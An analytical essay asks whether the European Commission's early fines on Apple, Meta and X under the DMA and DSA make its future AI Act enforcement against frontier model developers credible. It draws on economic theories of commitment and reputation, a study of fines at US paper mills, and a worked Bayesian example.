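# Does early enforcement against platforms make future frontier AI rules credible?

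## The laws involved and the problem of credible enforcement

Three recent European Union laws allow the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to fine technology companies a share of their worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest digital intermediaries, such as app stores and search engines. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence, and part of it covers the developers of general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission issued its first DMA fines in April 2025 and its first DSA fine that December. Its power to fine model developers dates only from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

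Suppose a developer's internal tests suggest that its new model can break into company networks. The safeguards are unfinished, a competitor is about to release a similar model, and releasing now might well breach the AI Act. The managers know that the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers steer customers to offers outside the App Store, and fined the social network X €120 million, partly over a misleading blue checkmark. Why should those fines affect their decision, when neither case involved dangerous AI?

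AI developers may be able to learn from the fines against platforms how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. In early December 2026 they have only four months of AI Act enforcement to go by, so they have to guess from how the Commission has treated other companies. Credibility here means how strongly firms expect the Commission to enforce a rule against them when they break it. It affects the expected penalty, which is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes a breach, multiplied by the size of the punishment and reduced for delay. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If its managers put the chance of that fine at one in ten, the expected penalty is about €30 million, and less if payment is years away. Legislators can set the maximum fine, but not the probability that managers assign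 to it.

Economists call the difficulty here a commitment problem. A threat is hard to believe when the person making it may later prefer not to carry it out. For example, a teacher announces that late essays get a zero. The threat is easy to make, and if the whole class believes it, nobody is late and the teacher never has to act. Then a good pupil hands in an essay a day late. Giving the zero can't undo the delay, and it will bring an angry parent, a complaint to the head and a week of meetings. Letting it go is easier and perhaps kinder, but the rest of the class will see this and may stop believing the threat.

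### Why a regulator might back down

The Commission is often in the teacher's position. A fine does not undo the breach, and imposing one can be expensive.

Litigation is part of the expense of enforcement. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (Jóźwiak, 2025), written days before the first DSA fine, attributed the Commission's slowness partly to the need for evidence that would survive a court challenge from companies that can afford a long one. In Google Shopping, an older competition case, the Commission took almost seven years to go from its initial investigation to a final decision. The Commission also had to build its DSA team almost from scratch, and its AI staff is small. The two units that enforce the AI Act have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Spending years defending one decision leaves officials less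 time to investigate other companies.

The effect of political pressure is harder to measure. The Commission sent X its provisional objections in July 2024, and in April 2025 anonymous sources expected a penalty that summer. None came until December, and trade talks with the United States continued in the meantime. The Commission denied that the DSA was a bargaining chip, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the talks explain. Jóźwiak's more durable point is that the DSA's design gives foreign governments one obvious target for pressure. Its drafters gave the Commission central control so that enforcement would not fragment across national authorities, but the Commission is a political body, not an independent regulator. US pressure has continued. When the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned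 that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described an EU that depends deeply on American software companies, is a distant third in AI behind the United States and China, and badly wants to catch up. Because the EU is courting investment in AI infrastructure, it also has some economic reason to worry about its reputation among the companies that might build that infrastructure or keep their newest products out of Europe.

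European industry has asked for leniency too. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, reported that the heads of more than 40 European companies had requested a two-year pause in a letter. The signatories included ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, a French developer that falls under the same model rules as OpenAI. Legislators later granted part of the request. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but kept the August 2026 date for enforcement against model developers. It is less clear how far sympathy for local firms would restrain the Commission from acting against a foreign one. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* observed that the AI Act will overwhelmingly police non-European companies, and a fine on one of those would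 hurt few European shareholders. But if the Commission spared Mistral while fining an American competitor, it would give Washington an obvious reason to complain.

Any of these considerations can make leniency look sensible in a particular case. A firm that knows this will discount the threat beforehand.

### The three laws

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, companies the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their services to reach customers. Under the text of the DMA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion of yearly turnover in the EU for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU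 in each of the last three years. The law firm Noerr's *EU digital competition law* (2026) listed seven gatekeepers in January 2026: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft. Among other rules, a gatekeeper may not combine people's data across its services without their consent, and it must let businesses promote offers that customers can take up elsewhere. The Commission enforces these rules and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20% if it repeats the same or a similar breach within eight years.

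The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population (EU Law Analysis, 2026), and that the Commission has designated as very large. Their main duty is open-ended, unlike the specific duties in the DMA. Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) requires providers to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then reduce the risks they find. Only the Commission can enforce these risk duties, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

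The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to developers of models that can do many different tasks and fit into many different products, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). These developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They have heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", the closest legal category to frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time. Under the classification rule, *Article 51* (European Commission), a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

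Developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over the model. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the law firm Freshfields, only the Commission can enforce the rules, and it entrusts the work to its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

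For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fines are €10 billion under the DMA (€20 billion for a repeat infringement), €6 billion under the DSA and €3 billion under the AI Act. The AI Act's €15 million figure matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million.

### The steps of a case

DMA and DSA cases follow much the same path. The Commission usually starts with a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. Officials can also inspect a company's premises and interview people who consent. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover, even if it has otherwise obeyed the law.

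If the suspicion remains, the Commission opens proceedings, which does not commit it to any result. If the evidence supports the suspicion, the Commission sends the company a written statement of the suspected breaches, called preliminary findings. The company may respond before the Commission makes a decision. Under the DMA, the Commission must also explain at this stage what it thinks the company should do to fix the breaches. The DMA sets a non-binding target of finishing within twelve months of opening proceedings.

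From there a case can end in a non-compliance decision, a formal finding that the company broke the law, which normally comes with a fine and an order to change. Alternatively, the company can offer changes, and the Commission can make them legally enforceable as "binding commitments" and close the case without finding a breach. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) records that on 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X and accepted commitments from TikTok. Both cases were wholly or partly about advertising transparency. Commitments get results sooner, but they teach other firms less about the penalties for a breach. The Commission can reopen a DMA case if the company breaks its commitments, if it supplied misleading information, or if the promised changes do not work.

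A company that ignores a decision faces periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, that is nearly €14 million a day. The DSA also provides a last resort for persistent breaches that cause serious harm and involve crimes threatening people's life or safety. In these cases, the Commission can ask national authorities to seek a court order temporarily suspending the service, according to its overview of the procedure, *El marco de aplicación en virtud de la Ley de Servicios Digitales*.

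The company can challenge the decision before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Apple and Meta have both challenged their DMA fines in court. A challenge can take years, during which other firms do not know whether the penalty will stand.

An AI Act case, like one under the platform laws, includes preliminary findings, possible binding commitments and review in Luxembourg, where the judges may cancel, reduce or raise a fine. Poor answers to an information request carry a higher maximum fine than under the platform laws, because the AI Act applies the same 3% ceiling to them as to any other breach. But the AI Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations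 for providers*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

### Why the platform record might bear on AI

The most obvious link is that the Commission, which fined Apple and X, also has to decide whether to fine model developers, with the same American government objecting in both cases. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen speaks for it on both the DSA and the AI Act.

The platform laws and the AI rules also cover some of the same companies. Google is a gatekeeper, runs very large platforms and develops Gemini. Meta is in a similar position and has refused to sign the Code of Practice. X is affiliated with the AI developer xAI, which signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security and whose chatbot Grok became the subject of a DSA investigation in January 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine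 on 31 August, with duties that start at the end of December 2026. These firms have direct experience of platform enforcement, or could soon. Anthropic is not on Noerr's list of gatekeepers and would have to learn mostly from what happens to other companies.

The laws also use similar tools. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calls DSA enforcement the closest precedent for the AI Office and says the AI Act's binding commitments closely resemble those of EU competition law. The Commission has also applied the DMA directly to AI, ordering Google in July 2026 to give competing AI services equal access to features on Android phones.

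The AI Act has lower fines than the Digital Services Act and a newer enforcement team. Many of the harms it addresses have not happened yet, whereas X's checkmark was already visible to anyone. No one can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it, while a platform can still redesign a button after losing a case.

So the managers in the example have reason to care only if two claims hold. The first is that early cases change what firms expect. Christoph believes this happened under the DSA, where platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings, even though no fine followed in the first year. That is an impression, not a measured effect. In Jóźwiak's gloomier reading, platforms filled the gap left by the Commission's slow start with largely self-serving accounts of their own risks. Some campaigners are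 acting on Christoph's view. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise an open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Early December 2026 falls within that period.

The other claim is that a developer who expects punishment would delay a model's release, finish its safeguards or keep it off the market. This could be false even if the cases against Apple and X have convinced every developer that the Commission will enforce the rules. Managers might be certain of a fine of 3% of turnover and still think it would cost less than letting a competitor release first.

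## How punishing one firm can change what others expect

Managers considering breaking a rule have to guess how officials will respond. The standard theory of how punishment affects such decisions comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the deterrent is the expected penalty, which is the probability of conviction, p, times the punishment, f.

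Raising the probability of punishment takes police, judges and juries, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money by catching very few of them and imposing very large fines on those few. The Commission can't do this with AI developers, because the AI Act caps fines. Once a fine is at the cap, the Commission can strengthen the deterrent only by raising the probability of punishment, or at least firms' estimate of it.

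Becker also mentioned that people with experience of the courts commonly think offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. In Becker's model this holds only for offenders who like risk, so a cautious company would respond more to the size of the fine.

### Policies that are best only in advance

A regulator may not be able to raise firms' estimates of the chance of a fine just by promising to fine every serious breach. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why such a promise can fail even when the policymaker is competent and means well.

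In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it could announce that it will never build dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would build their houses elsewhere, and the government would never have to leave anyone unprotected. But people can see that once the houses exist, it will make sense to protect them, so they build there anyway and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents pose a similar problem. Once a product has been invented, society gains most if anyone may copy it, so a government that decided each case afresh would never grant protection. Inventors who foresaw this would have much less reason to invent.

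Kydland and Prescott called a policy "consistent" if officials choose the best action at each date, taking past decisions as given. In their two-period version, firms choose x₁ and then x₂, officials choose π₁ and then π₂, and S measures how well society does. By the time officials choose π₂, x₁ is history, so they weigh only the effects that π₂ can still have. A plan made at the start would count one more term:

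(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the brackets measures how much firms change their early conduct because of what they expect officials to do later, and the part inside measures how much that change matters to society, both directly and through what firms do next. With fines, x₁ is a firm's decision to break a rule and π₂ is the regulator's decision to punish it, so the term that officials leave out is the fine's deterrent effect. Leaving it out is harmless only if firms ignore future enforcement or if their early conduct makes no difference to society.

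This problem can arise even when officials are honest and farsighted. An official may be right that a settlement is better than five years in court. But the breach has already happened, and nothing makes the official count the effect that an expected fine would have had on it. Kydland and Prescott therefore preferred binding rules to case-by-case judgement. The DMA, the DSA and the AI Act are only partly binding in this sense, since each sets out duties and maximum fines but leaves the Commission to decide whether to fine at all.

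### Giving the decision to somebody else

Another remedy is to give enforcement to people with different incentives. Majone used this idea in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996) and later work to explain why democracies create independent agencies. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) explains that elected politicians struggle to make believable promises because they rarely look past the next election and because one parliament cannot bind the next. An agency head with a long fixed term, whom ministers cannot dismiss over policy, has less to gain from relaxing enforcement.

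In a 2002 study, Gilardi then tested whether governments behave as this theory predicts by scoring the formal independence of 33 regulators in seven western European countries, including who appoints the head and who controls the budget. Regulators had more independence in economic fields such as electricity and telecommunications than in social fields such as food safety, which are probably closer to rules on dangerous AI models. They had less independence in countries where many parties could block a change of policy, which fits the theory because promises there are already harder to reverse. Contrary to the theory, exposure to the world economy made no difference. A model with the type of regulation, the number of blocking parties and the interaction between them accounted for about 47% of the variation in independence. Gilardi's later book, *Delegation in the Regulatory State*, covered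 17 countries and again found that governments delegated more where they needed credibility or wanted to bind their successors.

Governments that delegate enforcement to gain credibility may not get it. Guidi (2015), in *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement*, compared the competition agencies of EU member states between 1993 and 2009. These agencies enforce the same EU competition policy but vary greatly in formal independence. Guidi used foreign investment as a sign of investors' confidence and inflation as a sign of cartels and other abuses, and found that independence had no significant effect on either. Both measures are blunt, since a competition agency deals with few firms and many other things affect inflation. Guidi also accepted that independence in practice might matter more than independence on paper. But if legal independence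 greatly increased credibility, the effect might have shown up over 17 years.

The Commission is not part of any national government, but it is a political body, as Jóźwiak pointed out. *The crisis of long-termism* traces how the Commission and other EU institutions based their authority on a claim to pursue long-term goals, away from the pressures of national elections. It argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated in a period of volatility and emergency government. Firms therefore have reason to consider the Commission's actions as well as its legal position.

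### Building a reputation

A fine may influence the next firm as well as the one that pays it. Game theorists had trouble deriving this seemingly obvious effect formally, a problem known as the chain-store paradox, after a model by the economist Reinhard Selten.

Suppose a chain store has a monopoly in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival does, the chain can share the market, for a payoff of 0, or start a price war, for a payoff of −1. The chain's only reason to fight is to scare off later rivals. In the last town there are none, so the chain will share. The rival in the nineteenth town knows that a price war there can't affect the twentieth, so it expects the chain to share with it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival opens a shop.

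*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolves the paradox by making rivals slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. They think the chain is probably "weak", with the payoffs above, but might be "strong", meaning that it benefits from price wars. A weak chain now has a reason to fight, because if it shares the market even once, rivals take this as proof that it is weak and all the later ones can enter safely.

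The effect can be large. In the paper's example, rivals see only a 10% chance that the chain is strong, and a rival gains as much from peaceful entry as it would lose in a price war. With 20 towns, rivals stay out of the first 17. Even a weak chain would fight any entrant in nearly all of these towns because it still has so much to protect. A rival enters when three towns are left, and by the model's formulas a weak chain then fights with a probability of one third. If rivals see a fight there, their estimate of the chance that the chain is strong rises from 10% to 25%.

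The chain deters rivals for most of the game, even though they think it is 90% likely to be weak, because they expect a weak chain to act tough to protect its reputation. By analogy, the Commission can deter firms that doubt it likes confrontation, but only if they believe it expects to need its reputation later.

In a companion paper, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result. They also showed that a reputation is worth more, and justifies greater sacrifices, when its owner can use it more often and with shorter waits in between. Even a slight suspicion that the incumbent always fights can be enough to deter most challengers. Suppose a challenger earns 1 from peaceful entry, 0 if it meets a price war, and at least 0.75 if it stays out. If challengers initially see roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent always fights,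 then an incumbent that does always fight will face at most four of them, however many markets there are. But no reputation deters challengers whose alternatives are so poor that they would enter even if a price war were certain.

In theory, a reputation can form but doesn't have to. Milgrom and Roberts analyzed a game that has no last round and in which everyone knows the payoffs. In one stable outcome, the incumbent always fights, which deters everyone from entering. In another, the incumbent never fights and everyone enters, whatever has happened before. Expectations partly sustain themselves, so if firms are sure that past cases are irrelevant, a regulator may struggle to change their minds.

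Challengers may have reputations too. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson gave a single rival many chances to enter and made each side unsure of the other's payoffs. The result resembles a game of chicken, in which both sides accept losses because each hopes the other will give up first. A large platform that appeals every decision may be doing something similar. Even if the platform loses the appeal, the Commission may hesitate to open another case against it.

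### An invented example

Made-up numbers make it easier to see how a regulator's reputation changes. Suppose firms think there is a 30% chance that a regulator is resolute. A resolute regulator fines companies for 90% of clear breaches and misses the rest through bad luck or lack of evidence, while a weak one fines them for 40%. Suppose the regulator then fines a company.

In a hypothetical group of 100 regulators that each face one clear breach, 30 are resolute and 70 are weak. If 27 of the resolute regulators and 28 of the weak ones impose a fine, there are 55 fines in total. Seeing a regulator impose a fine therefore raises the chance that it is resolute from 30% to 27/55, or about 49%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which the rivals in Kreps and Wilson's model also use to revise their beliefs.

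Fining a firm might also bring so much litigation or political trouble that a weak regulator does it in only 10% of clear breaches. The 70 weak regulators would then issue seven fines instead of 28, and 27 of the 34 fines would come from resolute regulators. The estimate rises to about 79%. A fine that causes trouble for the regulator is better evidence of resolve, because a weak regulator would probably have avoided it.

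| | Weak regulator fines in 40% of clear breaches | Weak regulator fines in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the regulator is resolute, at the start | 30% | 30% |
| after a fine | 49% | 79% |
| after a clear breach without a fine | 7% | 5% |
| Chance of a fine for the next clear breach, at the start | 55% | 34% |
| after a fine | 65% | 74% |
| after a clear breach without a fine | 43% | 14% |

The lower half of the table matters more to a manager because it gives the probability of punishment, the p in Becker's formula. Another fine more than doubles that probability when weak regulators seldom fine firms, but adds only about ten percentage points when even weak regulators fine often.

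Leaving one clear breach unpunished sharply lowers the estimate in both columns. If weak regulators fine in 40% of cases, two later fines don't quite restore it to the original 30%. If they fine in 10% of cases, one later fine restores it exactly. The effect is stronger in Kreps and Wilson's model, where a strong chain store never backs down, so a single retreat convinces rivals that the chain is weak.

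Real firms seldom get such a clean signal. They may not know whether a breach was clear, and a case without a decision may just be slow. Suppose that after two years a resolute regulator would still be working on 60% of its cases and a weak one on 90%. Firms that see a case still undecided then should lower their estimate of the chance that the regulator is resolute from 30% to about 22%, a much smaller drop than if the regulator had openly let the company go.

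The example also assumes that the weak regulator's behaviour is fixed, but a weak regulator that cares about its reputation would fine more often in the early cases. If it fined 90% of the time, firms would learn nothing from a fine and their estimate would stay at 30%. They would still face a 90% chance of a fine, though, for as long as the regulator kept this up.

### From one law to another

An AI developer watching the platform cases also has to guess whether they are evidence of how the AI Act will be enforced. In the chain-store models, what happens in one town affects what rivals in other towns expect because they believe they all face the same opponent. Milgrom and Roberts therefore expected reputations to matter where challengers see the markets as similar.

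Continuing the invented example, suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that the AI enforcer shares the platform enforcer's character. If it doesn't, the platform cases are irrelevant and the chance that the AI enforcer is resolute stays at 30%. After a costly platform fine, that chance becomes half of 79% plus half of 30%, or about 55% overall. The probability of a fine for a clear breach of the AI rules rises from 34% to 54%, compared with 74% under the platform law. If the Commission had let the platform go, the chance that the AI enforcer is resolute would have fallen to about 17%.

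The result depends heavily on the 50% link. With a link of 80%, the estimate after a fine is about 70%, and with a link of 20%, it is 40%. Developers could reasonably choose a high figure because the Commission decides in both fields, or a low one because its AI staff is small and the evidence is more technical. They may also question how much the platform cases show, since a regulator willing to fine companies for misleading checkmarks may still be unable to prove that a developer's risk assessment was inadequate.

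### Fines at American paper mills

Some of this can be tested in industries where regulators have been fining companies for decades. In the closest test, *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) asked whether a fine on one paper mill changed the conduct of other mills under the same regulator.

The study covered 217 large US pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their own discharges of two common water pollutants every month, and managers who falsified a report risked prison. The mills committed 423 violations, but regulators issued only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000. The model estimated each mill's chance of a violation in a given month. It separated the effect of fining any mill in the state from the extra effect of fining that mill itself, and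 it controlled for inspections, production capacity, season and past emissions.

In the year after an additional fine, the probability of a violation across the state fell by 67%. The effect shared by all the mills cut violations by 64% on its own, and the rest of the drop came from the punished mill's extra response. The mills seem to have learned almost as much from a neighbour's punishment as from their own. A simple comparison without the controls gave a similar result, with 62% fewer violations in years that followed a fine.

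The effect faded quickly. In the second year the estimated reduction was about 27%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If technology companies forget at the same rate, the Commission's first DMA fines, from April 2025, had lost much of their effect by early December 2026. But companies may remember a fine of hundreds of millions of euros for longer than one of $48,000.

Shimshack and Ward found no detectable effect from the 44 formal orders and notices that regulators issued without a fine. This gives some reason to doubt Christoph's impression that steps short of a fine made platforms take the DSA more seriously, and to be cautious about the AI Office's preference for technical dialogue. But preliminary findings under the DSA can lead to a far larger fine than any the mills faced, so companies may take them more seriously than a mill would take a notice from a state agency.

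The result rests on 24 fines from eight authorities, and regulators did not impose them at random. A state that appointed a tougher director might have started fining mills and also deterred violations in other ways, which would make the fines look more effective than they were. Fines might also follow runs of violations that would have ended anyway. That is less likely to explain the result, because violations clustered for no more than about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

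The setting was also unusually good for deterrence. Regulators could see most violations in the mills' own monthly reports, and better maintenance or more careful staff could often prevent further ones. AI developers also report on themselves, but no meter can measure whether a risk assessment is adequate, and delaying a model may cost far more than maintaining a treatment plant. Shimshack and Ward also assumed that mills respond only to enforcement in their own jurisdiction, so their study can't show whether a fine under one law changes expectations about another.

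Company size may also matter. *When and why do plants comply?*, a 2005 study of air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990, found that enforcement increased compliance, but that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Firms can also respond without improving their conduct. Earlier research that Shimshack and Ward reviewed found that steel plants were more likely to close if they could expect substantial regulatory action, and that firms placed less of their production in states with stricter rules. An AI developer could respond similarly by keeping a model out of Europe.

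Research on corporate crime as a whole is less encouraging about fines. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of attempts to deter such crime. It grouped the attempts into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues thought a mixture of interventions would probably work best, and suggested pairing regular inspections with education or cooperation.

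This evidence is shaky. 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public policy, gives the review a confidence rating of "low" in an evidence map. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised the review's diligence but called it a "tricky meta-analysis" and noted that the underlying studies had limits. The review may also understate how fines affect other firms. According to Shimshack and Ward, all earlier work on environmental enforcement against individual plants had measured only the punished plant's response. If studies of other kinds of corporate crime did the same, they would have missed most of an effect like the one at the paper mills. The AI Office's mix of dialogue, information requests and possible fines is still the type of approach that did best in the review, provided the fines are a real possibility.

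### When early enforcement lowers credibility

A fine shows other firms how large a penalty can be as well as how likely it is, and the amount may be lower than they feared. Suppose, in the costly version of the invented example, that managers had expected any fine to be €100 million. With a 34% chance of a fine, their expected penalty was €34 million. The regulator then fines a similar company €20 million. The managers now put the chance of a fine at 74% but its size at only €20 million, so their expected penalty falls to about €15 million. It would have risen only if the fine had exceeded about €46 million.

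Fines on the paper mills were small and still worked. Their size seemed to matter much less than whether the mills were fined at all, since a fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about 1% more. Firms may also fear bad publicity, a worse relationship with the regulator or a heavier fine the next time. But a mill probably gains little from exceeding its discharge limit for a month, whereas a company that expects to earn billions from a breach may simply budget for a modest fine. A regulator can limit the damage from a low fine by explaining the reason for it, such as a brief breach or a new law, and by fining the next breach more heavily.

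Losing in court is another danger. Suppose firms believe that 90% of fines survive an appeal, and a defeat makes them lower this to 60%. With a 74% chance of a fine, the chance of a penalty that lasts falls from 66% to 44%. That is a serious drop, but 44% is still higher than the 31% before the regulator had fined anyone, because firms have learned that the regulator is willing to try. A defeat would do more harm if it made the regulator timid, or if the judges rejected its whole reading of the law rather than a mistake in one case. A regulator could avoid defeats by bringing only the easiest cases, but firms with complicated breaches would soon notice that they were unlikely to be fined.

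Backlash is harder to answer because it can change the law itself. Imposing a fine despite harm to local companies or retaliation from abroad is good evidence of resolve, but the same harm or retaliation may lead politicians to weaken the rules. Even the most resolute enforcer cannot stop a legislature from doing so. Milgrom and Roberts's result about repeated use also implies that a reputation for enforcement is worth less to officials who expect lawmakers to rewrite the rules in two years, so they have less reason to build one. Firms can work this out too and may decide to wait for the new rules.

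In the invented example, a fine raises the chance of punishment for the next breach from 34% to 74%. If firms previously thought the law was safe, the backlash would have to push its chance of surviving below about 46% to leave them with a lower chance of punishment than at the start. The threshold is higher, at about 63%, for AI developers, who apply only part of the lesson from a platform case to themselves. A law may not survive even if regulators hold back. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before the Commission could fine any model developer.

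## Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act

Gatekeepers had to start complying with the DMA on 7 March 2024. On 25 March the Commission opened its first non-compliance investigations, two of which led to the first fines under the law, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. The Commission also ordered each company to change its practices by a deadline, so the cases also show how effective such orders are once a company starts to bargain over them.

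### How the two cases led to fines

Apple's case was about "steering", or directing app users to offers outside the app. A music service, for example, may charge less on its own website than in its iPhone app, where Apple takes a commission. The DMA lets the developer, free of charge, tell app users about the cheaper offer and sell it to them. Apple's terms allowed developers to steer customers only through a link to a web page, according to Fortune (2024). The Commission sent Apple preliminary findings on 24 June 2024, and Apple announced changes in August.

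Meta's case was about a choice it had offered Facebook and Instagram users since November 2023. They could let Meta combine their personal data for advertising, or pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads. The DMA requires that people who refuse to have their data combined also be offered a service that uses less of it but is otherwise equivalent. Meta received preliminary findings on 1 July 2024. That November it introduced a free version with less personalised ads and cut the subscription price, according to The Current.

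Apple and Meta both changed their terms within about four months of receiving preliminary findings, before the Commission had fined anyone under the DMA. This fits Christoph's impression that platforms respond to steps short of a fine, apparently unlike the American paper mills. But neither company's changes were enough to avoid a penalty.

The European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) announced both decisions on 23 April 2025. The Commission found that Apple had failed to show that its restrictions were necessary and proportionate, and ordered it to remove them and not to replace them with anything with an equivalent object or effect.

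Meta's failure to offer a third option was enough to establish a breach. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a legal commentary, notes that the decision also explained that users had not consented freely because Meta had far more power than they did, people who refused were worse off, and there was no free version without advertising based on their behaviour.

The Commission explained the amounts only briefly in public. It said that both fines reflected the gravity and duration of the breach, and in Meta's case it noted that these were the first non-compliance decisions under the DMA. Other companies could infer that it had been lenient with early offenders, but they could not work out how much it would fine the next one.

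Meta's fine covers only March to November 2024, when users had just the two original options. Meta then replaced that model with a version that has less personalised ads. The Commission was still assessing the new version when it imposed the fine and did not rule on whether it was lawful.

The decisions came 13 months after the investigations opened, one month over the DMA's non-binding target. That was quick compared with the Google Shopping case. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* described speed as the premise of the DMA, a reaction to slow competition cases against technology companies.

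Meta's head of global affairs accused the Commission of trying to "handicap successful American businesses", according to JURIST's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta €700M for breaching Digital Markets Act*. CCIA Europe, an industry association, called the enforcement opaque and discretionary. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the orders in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025) but doubted that such low fines would change the companies' behaviour.

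On the same day, the Commission closed another investigation of Apple without a fine. It had opened that case in March 2024 to check whether iPhone users could easily remove apps, change default settings and choose a browser. Apple largely did what the Commission wanted. It redesigned its browser choice screen, put the default settings in one menu and let users delete some of its own apps, including Safari. These changes probably threatened less of Apple's income than free steering would, because Apple collects a commission on developers' sales but no fee for its settings menu.

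### What Apple changed after the fine

Apple had 60 days to comply and announced new terms as the deadline expired on 26 June 2025. Fortune (2025) called this a last-minute bid to avoid further penalties. The terms gave developers more freedom to link to outside offers but added new charges for doing so. According to MacTech (2025), these were an initial acquisition fee, a store services fee and, for some apps, a "Core Technology Commission". Wolters Kluwer puts the acquisition fee at 2% of a sale and the store services fee at 5% to 13%, depending on the services included.

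The European Commission then had to judge whether the fees recreated the barrier it had ordered Apple to remove. In May 2026, it was still assessing whether Apple's changes were sufficient, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

That July, the Commission fined Google, partly for its own restrictions on steering, and *EU will DMA-Verfahren gegen Apple, Google und Meta abschließen* (2026), a German news report, said the Commission planned to finish most of its DMA cases against American technology companies that summer. On 18 August, Apple (2026) announced another set of terms, effective 1 October. These dropped the acquisition and store services fees and put every developer in the EU under the same contract.

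| How a customer buys | Apple's standard commission | Reduced commission | Apple's share of a €10 purchase at the standard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own payment system, in an App Store app | 26% | 15% | €2.60 |
| Another payment system, in an App Store app | 20% | 10% | €2.00 |
| A website, through a link in an App Store app | 15% | 10% | €1.50 |
| An app from another app store or the web | 5% | none announced | €0.50 |

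The reduced rates apply to small businesses and members of certain Apple programmes, which Apple says are the vast majority of developers. When developers use Apple's own payment system, the 15% rate also covers subscriptions after their first year.

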